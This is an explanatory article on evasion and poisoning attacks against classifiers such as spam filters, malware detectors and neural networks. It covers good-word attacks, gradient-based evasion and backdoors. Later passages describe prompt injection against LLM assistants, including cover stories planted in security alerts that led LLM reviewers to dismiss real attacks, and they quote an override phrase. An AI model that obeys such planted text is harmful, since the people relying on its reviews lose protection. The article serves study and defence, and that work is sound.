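# Evasion and poisoning attacks on classical machine learning, and what carried over to neural networks

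## What does it mean to attack a learned classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. In machine learning, a training algorithm derives the sorting rules from correctly labeled examples. Adversarial machine learning studies classifiers, and lately other learned systems, that someone is trying to make fail. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear filter while leaving it readable. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice had a similar effect on deep neural networks. Much of the later literature treats that finding as the beginning of the field, which Biggio and Roli regard as a mistake.

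### The same-distribution assumption

A spam filter first turns each email into a list of numbers, called features. A simple scheme has one feature per word in a vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm then takes a set of labelled messages (x, y) and picks, out of some family of functions, the function f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f).

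The loss ℓ penalises wrong answers, ρ(f) measures how complicated f is, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. The second term keeps the algorithm from memorising its training examples.

That sum includes only old messages, so expecting f to work on tomorrow's mail means assuming that new messages come from the same probability distribution as the training set. Statisticians call this stationarity. It is never quite true, since the content of people's mail drifts even without an attacker, but spammers also change their messages because of the filter. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that an attacker with some control over either the training messages or the later ones can easily break the assumption. In 2005, for instance, spammers began to put the sales pitch inside an attached picture, which left word-based filters with no words to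 score.

Cross-validation, the usual check on a classifier, does not catch this. The designer splits the collected data into parts, trains on some and tests on the rest, so the test messages follow the training distribution. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) replace that single distribution with a mixture. Within each class, a share of the messages follows the old distribution, and the rest follow whatever distribution the attacker's changes produce. Ordinary testing is the special case in which the attacker's share is zero.

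### The models

Linear classifiers compute a weighted sum of the features and compare it with a threshold:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with the verdict "spam" if g(x) ≥ 0.

A score like this is the model's decision function. Naive Bayes gets its weights by counting. If a word appears in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate mail, its weight is ln[(0.20 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.80)], or about 3.2. The method is called "naive" because it adds these weights as if words occurred independently within each class. Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum but fits all the weights together to make the training labels as probable as possible.

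A linear support vector machine (SVM) also separates the classes with a flat boundary. Training favours the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training points on either side. An SVM can also use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The score is then a weighted sum of similarities to certain training points, and the boundary can curve.

A decision tree applies a branching series of tests, each on a single feature, until it reaches a label. A forest is a set of trees, trained on varied samples of the data, that vote on the label. A neural network passes the input through layers, each of which computes many weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A deep network has many layers. For neural networks, linear models and most kernel machines, an attacker can compute the gradient, which is the direction in which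 a small change to the input changes the score fastest. A tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no gradient an attacker can follow. Some of the early attacks also target simple anomaly detectors, which learn only what normal data look like, for example by averaging them, and flag anything too far from that.

### Evasion, poisoning and three axes

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data so that a model trained on it makes the errors the attacker wants.

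*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory attacks, which do not. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, in which something malicious passes as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks on one or a few points to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker will accept any error in a broad class. The 2006 paper used a network intrusion detector as its running example. The 2010 paper used spam filtering instead and gave an example of every combination. It also narrowed availability attacks to those that work mostly through false positives, which for a spam filter are legitimate messages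 that it blocks.

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail does not |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Ahead of a campaign, send harmless messages built from its words, so that the retrained filter passes the campaign | Send spam padded with everyday words, so that the retrained filter blocks everyday mail |
| Exploratory | Replace common spam words with rarer synonyms | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam run, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

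The paper's own example illustrates the top left cell. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which is no longer a sales pitch. A filter that records only which words occur treats the two messages as identical. If the filter's owner retrains it on the innocent version, marked as legitimate, the pitch gets through later. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one particular message to deliver, and closer to indiscriminate if any of many variants would do. In the availability column, a targeted attacker wants to block a certain message or flood a certain person, and an indiscriminate one wants to make the filter or a whole organisation's mail unusable. Barreno and colleagues carried out the attack in the top right cell on SpamBayes, a popular statistical filter.

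The bottom right cell is a little forced. No learned component makes a mistake in the forged-sender case, and the 2010 paper notes that such attacks on learners are uncommon, probably because an attacker who cannot alter the training data has easier ways to deny service. The paper does suggest an attack that would involve the learner, in which the attacker sends so many pictures to a filter with slow image analysis that the backlog delays the mail.

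Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error on inputs in general, while targeted poisoning changes the decision only on chosen inputs. A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model err when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and behave normally otherwise. In much of the work on deep networks, however, a "targeted" attack is one that forces a particular wrong answer, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Biggio and Roli call this error-specific, to distinguish the choice of wrong answer from the choice of inputs to attack.

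### Knowledge and budget

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but assuming they do lets a defender estimate the worst damage. More often the attacker knows the features and the type of model but not the data or the parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar data, perhaps label them by querying the target, train a surrogate model on them and attack the surrogate, hoping the attack transfers to the target.

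A black-box attacker has only the model's answers or general knowledge of its task. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker ever has zero knowledge. Someone attacking a malware detector must at least know what kind of evidence it uses, because adding code that never executes has no effect on a detector that analyzes programs as they run. Likewise, anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and takes pixels as input.

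The attack budget is the limit on how much the attacker may change. Without a limit the problem is trivial, because a spammer could replace the whole message with a harmless one. For spam, the budget is usually a number of words. For images, it is a distance between the original and altered pixel values, such as the Euclidean distance (ℓ₂) or the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞). For poisoning, it is the number or fraction of training points the attacker controls, and even a small fraction can do harm. Kearns and Li proved, in a standard theoretical model of learning, that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the examples can in general stop a learner from reliably reducing its error to ε once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5 per cent, that is about 4.8 per cent of the data.

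### Feature space and problem space

The attacks described so far change a list of numbers, but a spammer has to send an email and a malware author has to ship a program that runs. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write Z for the problem space of real objects, X for the feature space of number lists, and φ: Z → X for the mapping from objects to their features. A feature-space attack finds a change δ to the features x such that the model misclassifies x + δ. The attacker then still needs a real object z′ whose features φ(z′) are close to x + δ.

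Turning a change in features into a change in the object is easy for a word-based spam filter, because switching a feature from 0 to 1 means typing a word. It is easier still for images, whose features are the pixels, but hard for programs. The mapping φ usually gives many objects the same features (as with the two watch messages), and some combinations of features match no object. For example, no email has a length of zero and also contains the word "refinance". If φ is differentiable, the attacker can propagate the gradient back through it to the input. Otherwise, the attacker has to search among real modifications, with the gradient as a rough guide at best.

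Pierazzi and colleagues also list four requirements for a real modification. The attacker must be able to make it automatically. The modified object must still do its job, which in practice means passing a set of tests, because no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the modification must survive preprocessing. They fault an earlier attack on Android malware detectors for failing the last requirement, because it added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions, and a defender can detect and remove unused permissions. Real changes also have side effects, since code pasted in to gain one feature brings its other features with it. A success rate measured in feature space is therefore likely to overstate how well an attack works on programs or documents.

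### The security evaluation curve

Damage depends on the attacker's budget, so a single accuracy figure "under attack" means little. A security evaluation curve plots performance against attack strength, starting from zero, where it equals the ordinary test result. In an example from Biggio and colleagues, the designer of a spam filter is choosing between a linear SVM and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They took the first 20,000 messages of a public corpus, TREC 2007, in order of date, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They measured the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, counting only false-positive rates up to 10 per cent, because losing legitimate mail is the more serious mistake.

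With no attack, the eight models did about equally well, so a designer could have picked any of them. The simulated attacker then had white-box knowledge and changed up to a fixed number of words in every test spam, inserting words typical of legitimate mail and disguising words typical of spam, starting with those with the largest weights. The measure fell steadily as the number of words grew, and reached zero for every model between 30 and 50 changed words, when all the test spam passed as legitimate. A spammer who had to guess the weights would presumably need to change more words. The curves of two models can also cross, so that the one with better accuracy under no attack does worse under a strong one. The choice then depends on how strong an attacker the designer expects.

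### The taxonomy in 2025

Most of these categories are still in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the reference taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the subject into predictive AI, which includes every classifier described above, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. For predictive AI, it keeps the terms "integrity" and "availability" but replaces "causative" and "exploratory" with "training-time" and "deployment-time". Attackers are white-box, gray-box or black-box, and surrogate attacks fall in the gray-box category. The taxonomy divides poisoning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning (in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly). Unlike the others, backdoor attacks require access at both stages, to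 plant the trigger in training and to show it later.

Privacy is now a third goal, covering attacks that extract training data or copy the model, though Biggio, Fumera and Roli's framework already included it. The exploratory availability cell, which had few examples, now has a clear one in energy-latency attacks, where the attacker sends inputs that increase a neural network's running time or power use. The 2010 example of the slow image filter used much the same idea.

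For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues keep poisoning, including its targeted and backdoor forms, but don't give evasion its own heading. In its place, they list two kinds of deployment-time attack. In direct prompting attacks, the attacker is the user and types the hostile input. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will read while serving someone else. Vassilev and colleagues add a new attacker capability, resource control, for indirect prompt injection, and trace many of these weaknesses to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. With a spam filter, by contrast, the text of a message could change only the message's score.

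They also add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. The best-known example, a jailbreak, resembles evasion because it is a crafted input to a trained model. But unlike a spammer, who only wants to get past the filter, the author of a jailbreak wants to use the model's output.

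## How were linear spam filters evaded?

Suppose a filter has a starting score (the w₀ of the earlier formula) of −1.0, has weights of +3.0 for "viagra" and +1.2 for "free", and blocks any message that scores above 0. A message with both words scores −1.0 + 3.0 + 1.2 = 3.2, so the filter blocks it. Suppose training also gave negative weights to three words common in the owner's ordinary mail: "meeting" (−1.1), "thesis" (−1.4) and "regards" (−0.8). If the spammer adds these three words to the end of the message, the score falls to 3.2 − 3.3 = −0.1 and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

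This is a good word attack. The spammer could also have disguised the bad words. Spelling the product "v1agra" lowers the score by 3.0 in one change, because the filter has never seen that spelling and has no weight for it. Adding "regards" more than covers the remaining 0.2. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that the only two ways past a Bayesian filter are to use more good words or fewer bad ones. Both work because the score is a sum, so enough good words will outweigh any bad one.

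### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out what a spammer who knows every weight of a naive Bayes filter should do. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ has a cost, Wᵢ, and a gain, ΔLOᵢ, which is the amount by which the change lowers the message's log-odds of being spam. The gap is the distance from the original score down to the threshold (3.2 in the toy example). The spammer wants the set of changes that

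minimises Σ Wᵢ, subject to Σ ΔLOᵢ ≥ gap,

with at most one change per feature. If even the cheapest set costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the message alone.

This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker picks items to get the most value under a weight limit. The spammer has to reach a required total gain with the least total effort. When some words take more effort than others, starting with the word that gives the most gain for its effort can be a mistake. Suppose the gap is 1.9 and effort is measured in letters added. "Thesis" gains 1.4 for six letters, while "notes" and "draft" gain 1.0 each for five. "Thesis" has the highest gain per letter, but closing the gap with it takes a second word, for a total of eleven letters. "Notes" and "draft" together close it with ten. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every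 case quickly.

Dalvi and colleagues get around this with dynamic programming, which builds the answer out of stored answers to smaller problems. They first round every gain to a whole number of small steps. Let C(i, w) be the lowest cost of bringing the score down by w steps using only the first i features. Then

C(i, w) = min over xᵢ′ of [Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + C(i − 1, w − ΔLOᵢ)],

where leaving the feature alone is an option with zero cost and zero gain. C is 0 once no steps remain, and infinite if steps remain but features do not. The program computes each C(i, w) once, so the work grows at most with the number of steps in the gap times the number of possible feature values. With steps of 0.1, the toy gap is 32 steps and the three good words give 11, 14 and 8, so the spammer needs all three. The answer is approximate only because of the rounding, and finer steps make it as accurate as one likes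 at the price of a bigger table.

If every added word counts equally against the spammer's limit, the spammer can simply add words in order of weight, most negative first. Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the unmodified spam messages, and all 481 after the attacker added up to 20 words to each. An attacker limited to adding 200 characters got 477 through, and one who could only swap words for synonyms got 408 through. The character-limited attack took about half a second per message, while the other two took under 5 milliseconds.

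The simulated spammer had the advantage of knowing the filter completely. Dalvi and colleagues assumed this so that they could then build a filter that anticipates the attack. The data probably helped the spammer too, since linguists' mail is full of words that hardly ever occur in spam.

### Guessing the words

Real spammers did not have the weights, and in 2002 Paul Graham thought that this would defeat them. The most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the jargon of a job. These differ from one recipient to the next, and a spammer has no way to find them out. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, quotes this argument and reviews the tests of it, starting with two of his own from 2004. (His "poisoning" includes what is here called evasion.)

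Graham-Cumming first added random words to a short spam message and sent the variants to POPFile, a Bayesian filter. Only 0.04 per cent got through. In the second attack, each message carried a web bug, a remote image that loads from a server when someone opens the mail, so the attacker learned which variants had arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on those results to find out which of the added words had helped. This worked, but it took 10,000 messages to a single user, and a mail program that does not load remote images stops it completely. Graham-Cumming called the two kinds of attack passive and active, and the terms remained in use.

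In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, also published in 2004, Wittel and Wu tested a better guess at which words to add to spam. They took one very short spam message, an advertisement for spyware removal, and added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. In one version of the attack, the words came from a dictionary, and in the other they came from a list of common English words with those typical of spam removed. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on messages drawn from a set of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

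CRM114 caught every variant. Adding common words even raised the variants' spam scores, possibly because some of the random sequences resembled ones it had learned from spam. SpamBayes did much worse. With 50 common words added, it put 984 of the 1,000 variants in its "unsure" category and passed none as legitimate, and with 100 it passed 943. Dictionary words were less effective. None of the variants passed with 100 dictionary words, and only 858 passed with 400. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped a little, reducing the number that passed with 100 common words from 943 to 735.

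It is hard to conclude much from a single message. Critics also pointed out that Wittel and Wu's emails had almost no header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. Their test does show that the choice of words matters, and that a word list that gets spam past one filter may be useless against another.

### The Hotmail study

Lowd and Meek ran the experiment on a realistic scale in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Hotmail volunteers had labelled messages as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek used 500,000 of these from before May 2004 for training and validation, and tested on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which is equivalent to logistic regression for this task. Both filters used nearly 290,000 features and served all users at once, so they had little of the protection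 that Graham attributed to personal vocabulary.

Lowd and Meek set each filter to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, a high rate that was partly due to users' labelling mistakes. At this setting the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes. To make the filters' weights comparable, they rescaled them so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 is therefore enough to get half of the blocked spam through. Most of their results are estimates of this kind, computed from average weights.

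The first of three passive attacks added random dictionary words to spam, and it backfired. The average dictionary word had a positive weight, meaning that the filter treated it as weak evidence of spam, so adding 132 of them would take the median spam message twice as far above the naive Bayes threshold as before. The weight was positive because most email was spam, and a lot of that spam already contained random words, since spammers had been trying this trick for some time.

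The second attack used the most frequent words in ordinary English, taken from news articles, written and spoken British English, or USENET discussion groups. These words helped, but they also appear in spam, so their weights are small and the spammer would need between about 850 and 2,100 of them. The third attack ranked words by how much more often they occurred in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam, which is close to how naive Bayes computes its weights. This reduced the number of words needed to 112 for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. Those are the best results from four collections of English, and a spammer with no feedback would not know which collection to use. The news articles that gave 112 for naive Bayes gave 735 for maximum entropy.

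An active attacker can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see how the filter classifies them. The attacker starts with one spam message and one legitimate one, removes words from the legitimate message, and then adds words from the spam, one at a time, until the classification changes. The last two versions differ by a single word and fall just on either side of the filter's threshold between spam and legitimate mail.

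The First-N algorithm adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely-spam message. Any word that makes the message pass is a good word, and the algorithm stops when it has N of them, whatever their strength. Best-N looks for the strongest good words by first adding a bad word to the message, so that weaker good words can no longer get it through. Suppose that the barely-spam message scores 0.1 on the toy filter. "Meeting", "thesis" and "regards" each get it through, so First-N treats them alike. Best-N adds "free", which raises the score to 1.3. Now "thesis" still gets the message through (−0.1), but "meeting" (0.2) and "regards" (0.5) do not, so "thesis" must be the strongest of the three. If more than N words pass this test, the algorithm discards the words that failed. If fewer pass, it keeps them and tests the words that failed with a different bad word.

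| Words needed to pass half of blocked spam | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | backfires | backfires |
| Frequent English words, best collection | 898 | 845 |
| Words frequent in English but not in spam, best collection | 112 | 149 |
| First-N | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Whether 60,000 queries are worth it depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek reckon that 100,000 test messages are a reasonable price for getting 10 million emails delivered, while 10,000 may be too many for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. First-N is often cheaper than the table suggests. In over 60 per cent of runs it found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 queries. (In a separate paper the same year, they gave a related query method with a proof that it works.)

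The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat with queries. It fits all its weights together instead of one by one, and gives a few words very large weights. On the rescaled measure, its most negative weight was −0.63, so two words with that weight would hide the median spam. The most negative weight in naive Bayes was −0.13, and hiding the same message would take eight such words. The average negative weight was about the same in both filters. A spammer who guesses mostly picks average words and so benefits little from the large weights, but one who uses Best-N searches for the words that carry them. Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

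The attack was also run on actual messages. The attacker drew words at random from a list of 1,000 found by First-N or Best-N, and added them one by one until the message passed or had 100 extra words. Naive Bayes blocked 63 per cent less spam than before with the First-N list, and 87 per cent less with the Best-N list. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99 per cent less with either list, until its owner retrained it on such messages. Filters set to block only 5 per cent of legitimate mail were easier to attack, so a stricter limit on lost legitimate mail would probably have let more spam through.

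Linear detectors still have this weakness. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests a linear detector for emails meant to hijack an AI assistant. Padding the attacks with random harmless emails did not change how many it caught, but repeating the words with the most negative weights, including "please" and "minutes", got attacks past it.

### Padding against models that read in order

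A linear filter ignores word order, so a model that reads text in sequence might be harder to fool. Compression-based filters were an early attempt at such a model. They train one model on spam and another on legitimate mail, each estimating how probable a character is after the preceding few, and compare how well the two predict a new message. Burago and Lowd, in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (2015), generated text to append to spam, assuming only that the attacker had a sample of mail like the filter's training data. The median spam message got through after growing by 11 per cent.

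Neural spam filters also take word order into account. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, to recognise spam. They found good words by attacking a stand-in, a linear-style SVM that scores word frequencies, and then added those words to spam sent to the neural filters. They found 11 such words for emails from the energy company Enron, including "kaminski" and "enrononline". This is the kind of private vocabulary Graham had in mind, and an attacker needs a sample of the target's mail to find it.

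At the start of a message, the 11 words got all the spam past both models. After the first sentence they got 27 to 38 per cent through, and at the end only 1 to 5 per cent, compared with 1 to 4 per cent without an attack. Tang and Li also worked the words into a sentence, in case a language model could detect a bare list, and this did about as well. They attribute the effect of position to early text setting the context for what follows. Their models read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, which offers a simpler explanation. Good words at the front may have pushed the sales pitch past that limit, and good words at the end of a longer email would have fallen outside it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a good word attack works on a language model that reads the whole message.

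Adding harmless bytes to malware is the equivalent of adding good words to spam. Windows ignores data appended to the end of a program, so attackers can add any amount without breaking it. Attacks on neural detectors usually target MalConv, a network that reads a file's raw bytes. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that an early attack, which used the network's gradient to help choose the appended bytes, evaded MalConv 60 per cent of the time, and that another, which put up to 1,000 bytes into unused parts of the file, succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

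More recent figures are much lower. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained MalConv on a large collection of Windows programs and found that padding the end of a file with random bytes, or with bytes copied from harmless programs, evaded it at most 1 per cent of the time. Bytes chosen with the gradient evaded it 2.6 per cent of the time with one kilobyte of padding and 16.8 per cent with ten. These low rates do not establish that the network is robust, because it had partly learned to recognise the tools used to build the harmless files. It flagged 30 per cent of harmless files built with an unfamiliar set of tools. Padding does not change the traces of those tools, or their absence, in the rest of the file, which may be why it had so little effect.

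Automatic generators combine padding with other changes, such as renaming a program's sections or deleting its signature. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes one called AMG, which learns by trial and error which changes work. It evaded EMBER, a detector built from decision trees, 53.84 per cent of the time. Files made to fool EMBER got past MalConv only 11.41 per cent of the time, and past commercial antivirus products 2.31 per cent of the time on average. As with Wittel and Wu's two filters, success against one detector was weak evidence that an attack would work on another.

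Detectors based on language models seem to be easier to evade by padding than MalConv. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) convert each program into a text description that includes the system functions it calls and the strings it contains. A language model takes this description and gives the probability of each possible answer to a set of questions. The strings come from the file, so the attacker controls part of the model's input. In a test on 111 files, 25 per cent benign padding cut detection from 88 to 50 per cent for one version of the detector, and from 91 to 63 per cent for the strongest version. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

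A language model can also respond to what the added text means. Canale had language models review security alerts in a simulated company network and dismiss the false alarms. The attacker controlled a few fields in each alert, such as a program's path or command line. Fixed commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Canale then had another model write the text, see only the verdict and try again, like an active attacker probing a spam filter. Cover stories succeeded, for instance that a debugger was running with approval for an urgent repair. Leaving aside alerts it wrongly dismissed even without the attacker's text, the smaller reviewer, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, dismissed 22 per cent of the remaining 27 attacks on the first try and 56 per cent within eight tries. Gemini 4 dismissed 17 per cent of 24 on the first try, and three more tries did not increase that share.

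## How were kernel machines and neural networks evaded by following the gradient?

The good word attacks on linear filters relied on a word having the same effect in every message. This is no longer true when the score isn't a weighted sum, and by about 2010 many researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. As evidence, Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 paper in which Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. The detector was an SVM with a radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel, which rates two files as less similar the further apart their features are. Their strongest attack succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of malicious files. Biggio recalled in a 2025 talk that the same attack had worked half the time on a linear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the kernel transformed the features in a way that an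 attacker could not easily invert.

The attack suited linear models, where an attacker can rank the features once and work down the list. In a kernel machine, the effect of each feature depends on all the others, so a change that lowers one file's score may raise another's. The success rate of 0.025 per cent could therefore mean that the model was hard to fool, or just that the attack moved the files in a poor direction. Finding out which required an attack based on the kernel machine's own scoring function. The attacker doesn't need to invert anything to do this and can simply follow the gradient of the score from the file's current position.

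### The 2013 attack

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built a general attack on this idea. The classifier gives each sample x a score g(x), positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the x that

minimises g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

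Here d_max is the attack budget. The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. Each term is 1 when x coincides with xᵢ and falls towards 0 as x moves away, at a rate set by h. The sum therefore estimates how densely legitimate samples lie around x, and λ sets its weight.

The attack includes a density term because training constrains the score only where there are training data. Elsewhere the score can take almost any value, so descent on the score alone may enter a region without data and stop where the score is flat but still positive. The density term pulls the sample towards known legitimate ones, where a negative score is more likely. Biggio and colleagues call this mimicry. The density term also makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need to make more changes.

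The search goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole expression at the current x and scale it to length 1.
2. Move x a short distance in the opposite direction.
3. If x is now further than d_max from x⁰, bring it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Repeat until a step no longer lowers the expression noticeably.

If the features are whole numbers, such as word counts, the attacker instead moves to the neighbouring point closest to the downhill direction.

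For a linear classifier the gradient of g is the list of weights, the same everywhere, and the method reduces to a good word attack. An SVM with an RBF kernel has the score

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the sum runs over training points, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious point and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is the weight that training gave the point, and γ sets how narrow the kernel is. Its gradient is

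∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

Going against this gradient moves x away from malicious training points and towards legitimate ones, and points far away have almost no influence.

Suppose the only feature is the number of times a keyword occurs. The training set has one malicious file with 5 occurrences and one legitimate file with 9, both with weight 1, and b is 0. The attacker's file has 4. With γ = 0.01, the slope at 4 is about −0.06, so adding occurrences lowers the score, and the file passes once it has more than 7. With γ = 0.1, the slope is about +0.10, so descent removes occurrences instead. The score falls but stays above 0, because the file remains closer to the malicious example. With this narrower kernel, the legitimate file is too far away to affect the slope much, and the density term addresses this problem.

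The same approach works for a neural network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit k computes δₖ = σ(Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is g = σ(Σₖ wₖδₖ + b), and by the chain rule

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ.

A change in feature i changes each hidden unit, and each hidden unit changes the output. The factor g(1 − g) is the slope of the output sigmoid. It is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999, so the score is almost flat around any sample that the network classifies with high confidence.

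### Digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first showed the attack on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a linear SVM on 100 examples to tell 3s from 7s, then changed a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, about as much as turning 20 of the picture's 784 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the SVM reliably misclassified the final picture, but the picture looked little like a 7. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the picture became a visible mixture of a 3 and a 7.

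The test on PDF files was closer to a real attack. A PDF file consists of objects labelled with keywords, and the detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, but anyone can add objects by appending a new version. Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed the counts only to increase, and d_max was the number of keywords added. They used 500 malicious files and 500 harmless ones, half for training and half for testing, and set each detector to flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files.

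The attacker could almost always evade the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords, usually the same one, /Linearized, repeatedly. SVMs with an RBF kernel took more changes to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust than either. For most malicious files, though, the descent on the network had stopped after a few steps because the score was flat. When Biggio and colleagues included the density term, the attack evaded the networks far more often and did considerably better against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, but it became less effective against the linear SVM.

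In a repeat of the test, the attacker trained a surrogate model on 100 files that the target had labelled, a fifth as many as the target had trained on. Without the density term, attacks built on the surrogate worked only slightly less often than attacks built on the target. The conditions favoured the attacker, since both models used the same learning algorithm and their files came from the same collections.

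The attack changed keyword counts, but an attacker could make most of these changes in a real file, for example by inserting comments or adding pages. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used the same attack on PDF detectors and found that nonlinear ones were vulnerable after all.

### Where descent still fails

Plain gradient descent fails against some kernel machines. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained RBF machines to tell 1s from 2s and tried to turn each 1 into a 2 within 30 steps. The attack always succeeded when γ was 0.05 or lower. Its success rate fell to 90.1 per cent at 0.1, 36.3 per cent at 0.125 and 1.5 per cent at 0.5, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed above 98 per cent. The cause is much the same as in the keyword example. When the gap between the two classes is wider than the reach of the kernel, descent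 gets stuck in the gap or moves in the wrong direction.

A success rate as low as that 1.5 per cent may reflect a weak attack rather than a secure machine. With all ten digits and γ = 0.5, plain gradient descent fooled the machine about 24 per cent of the time, because lowering the score of the winning class often lowered the runner-up's score too and left their order unchanged. Han and Rubinstein instead minimised the ratio of the winner's score to the runner-up's, and succeeded on every digit they tried. On a set of digits from US mail, the same change raised success only from 38.2 to 71.2 per cent. The ratio does not help with two classes, where one score is the negative of the other, so they had no better attack to try on the machine that gave 1.5 per cent.

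The belief that nonlinearity protects against evasion persisted for other models. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that RBF networks, neural networks that use the same kind of kernel as some kernel machines, are less vulnerable than ordinary ones. But Han and Rubinstein fooled an RBF network 79.9 per cent of the time with plain gradient descent.

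### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached nearly the same optimisation problem while trying to understand what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected that changing a network's answer would take a visible change to the object or its background. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that

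minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Finding the smallest change r that makes a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l is too hard to solve exactly, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is small when the network gives the changed image the label l, and c sets how much the size of the change counts. The paper searched for a value of c that gave a small change and still produced the wrong label. It minimised the objective with L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent.

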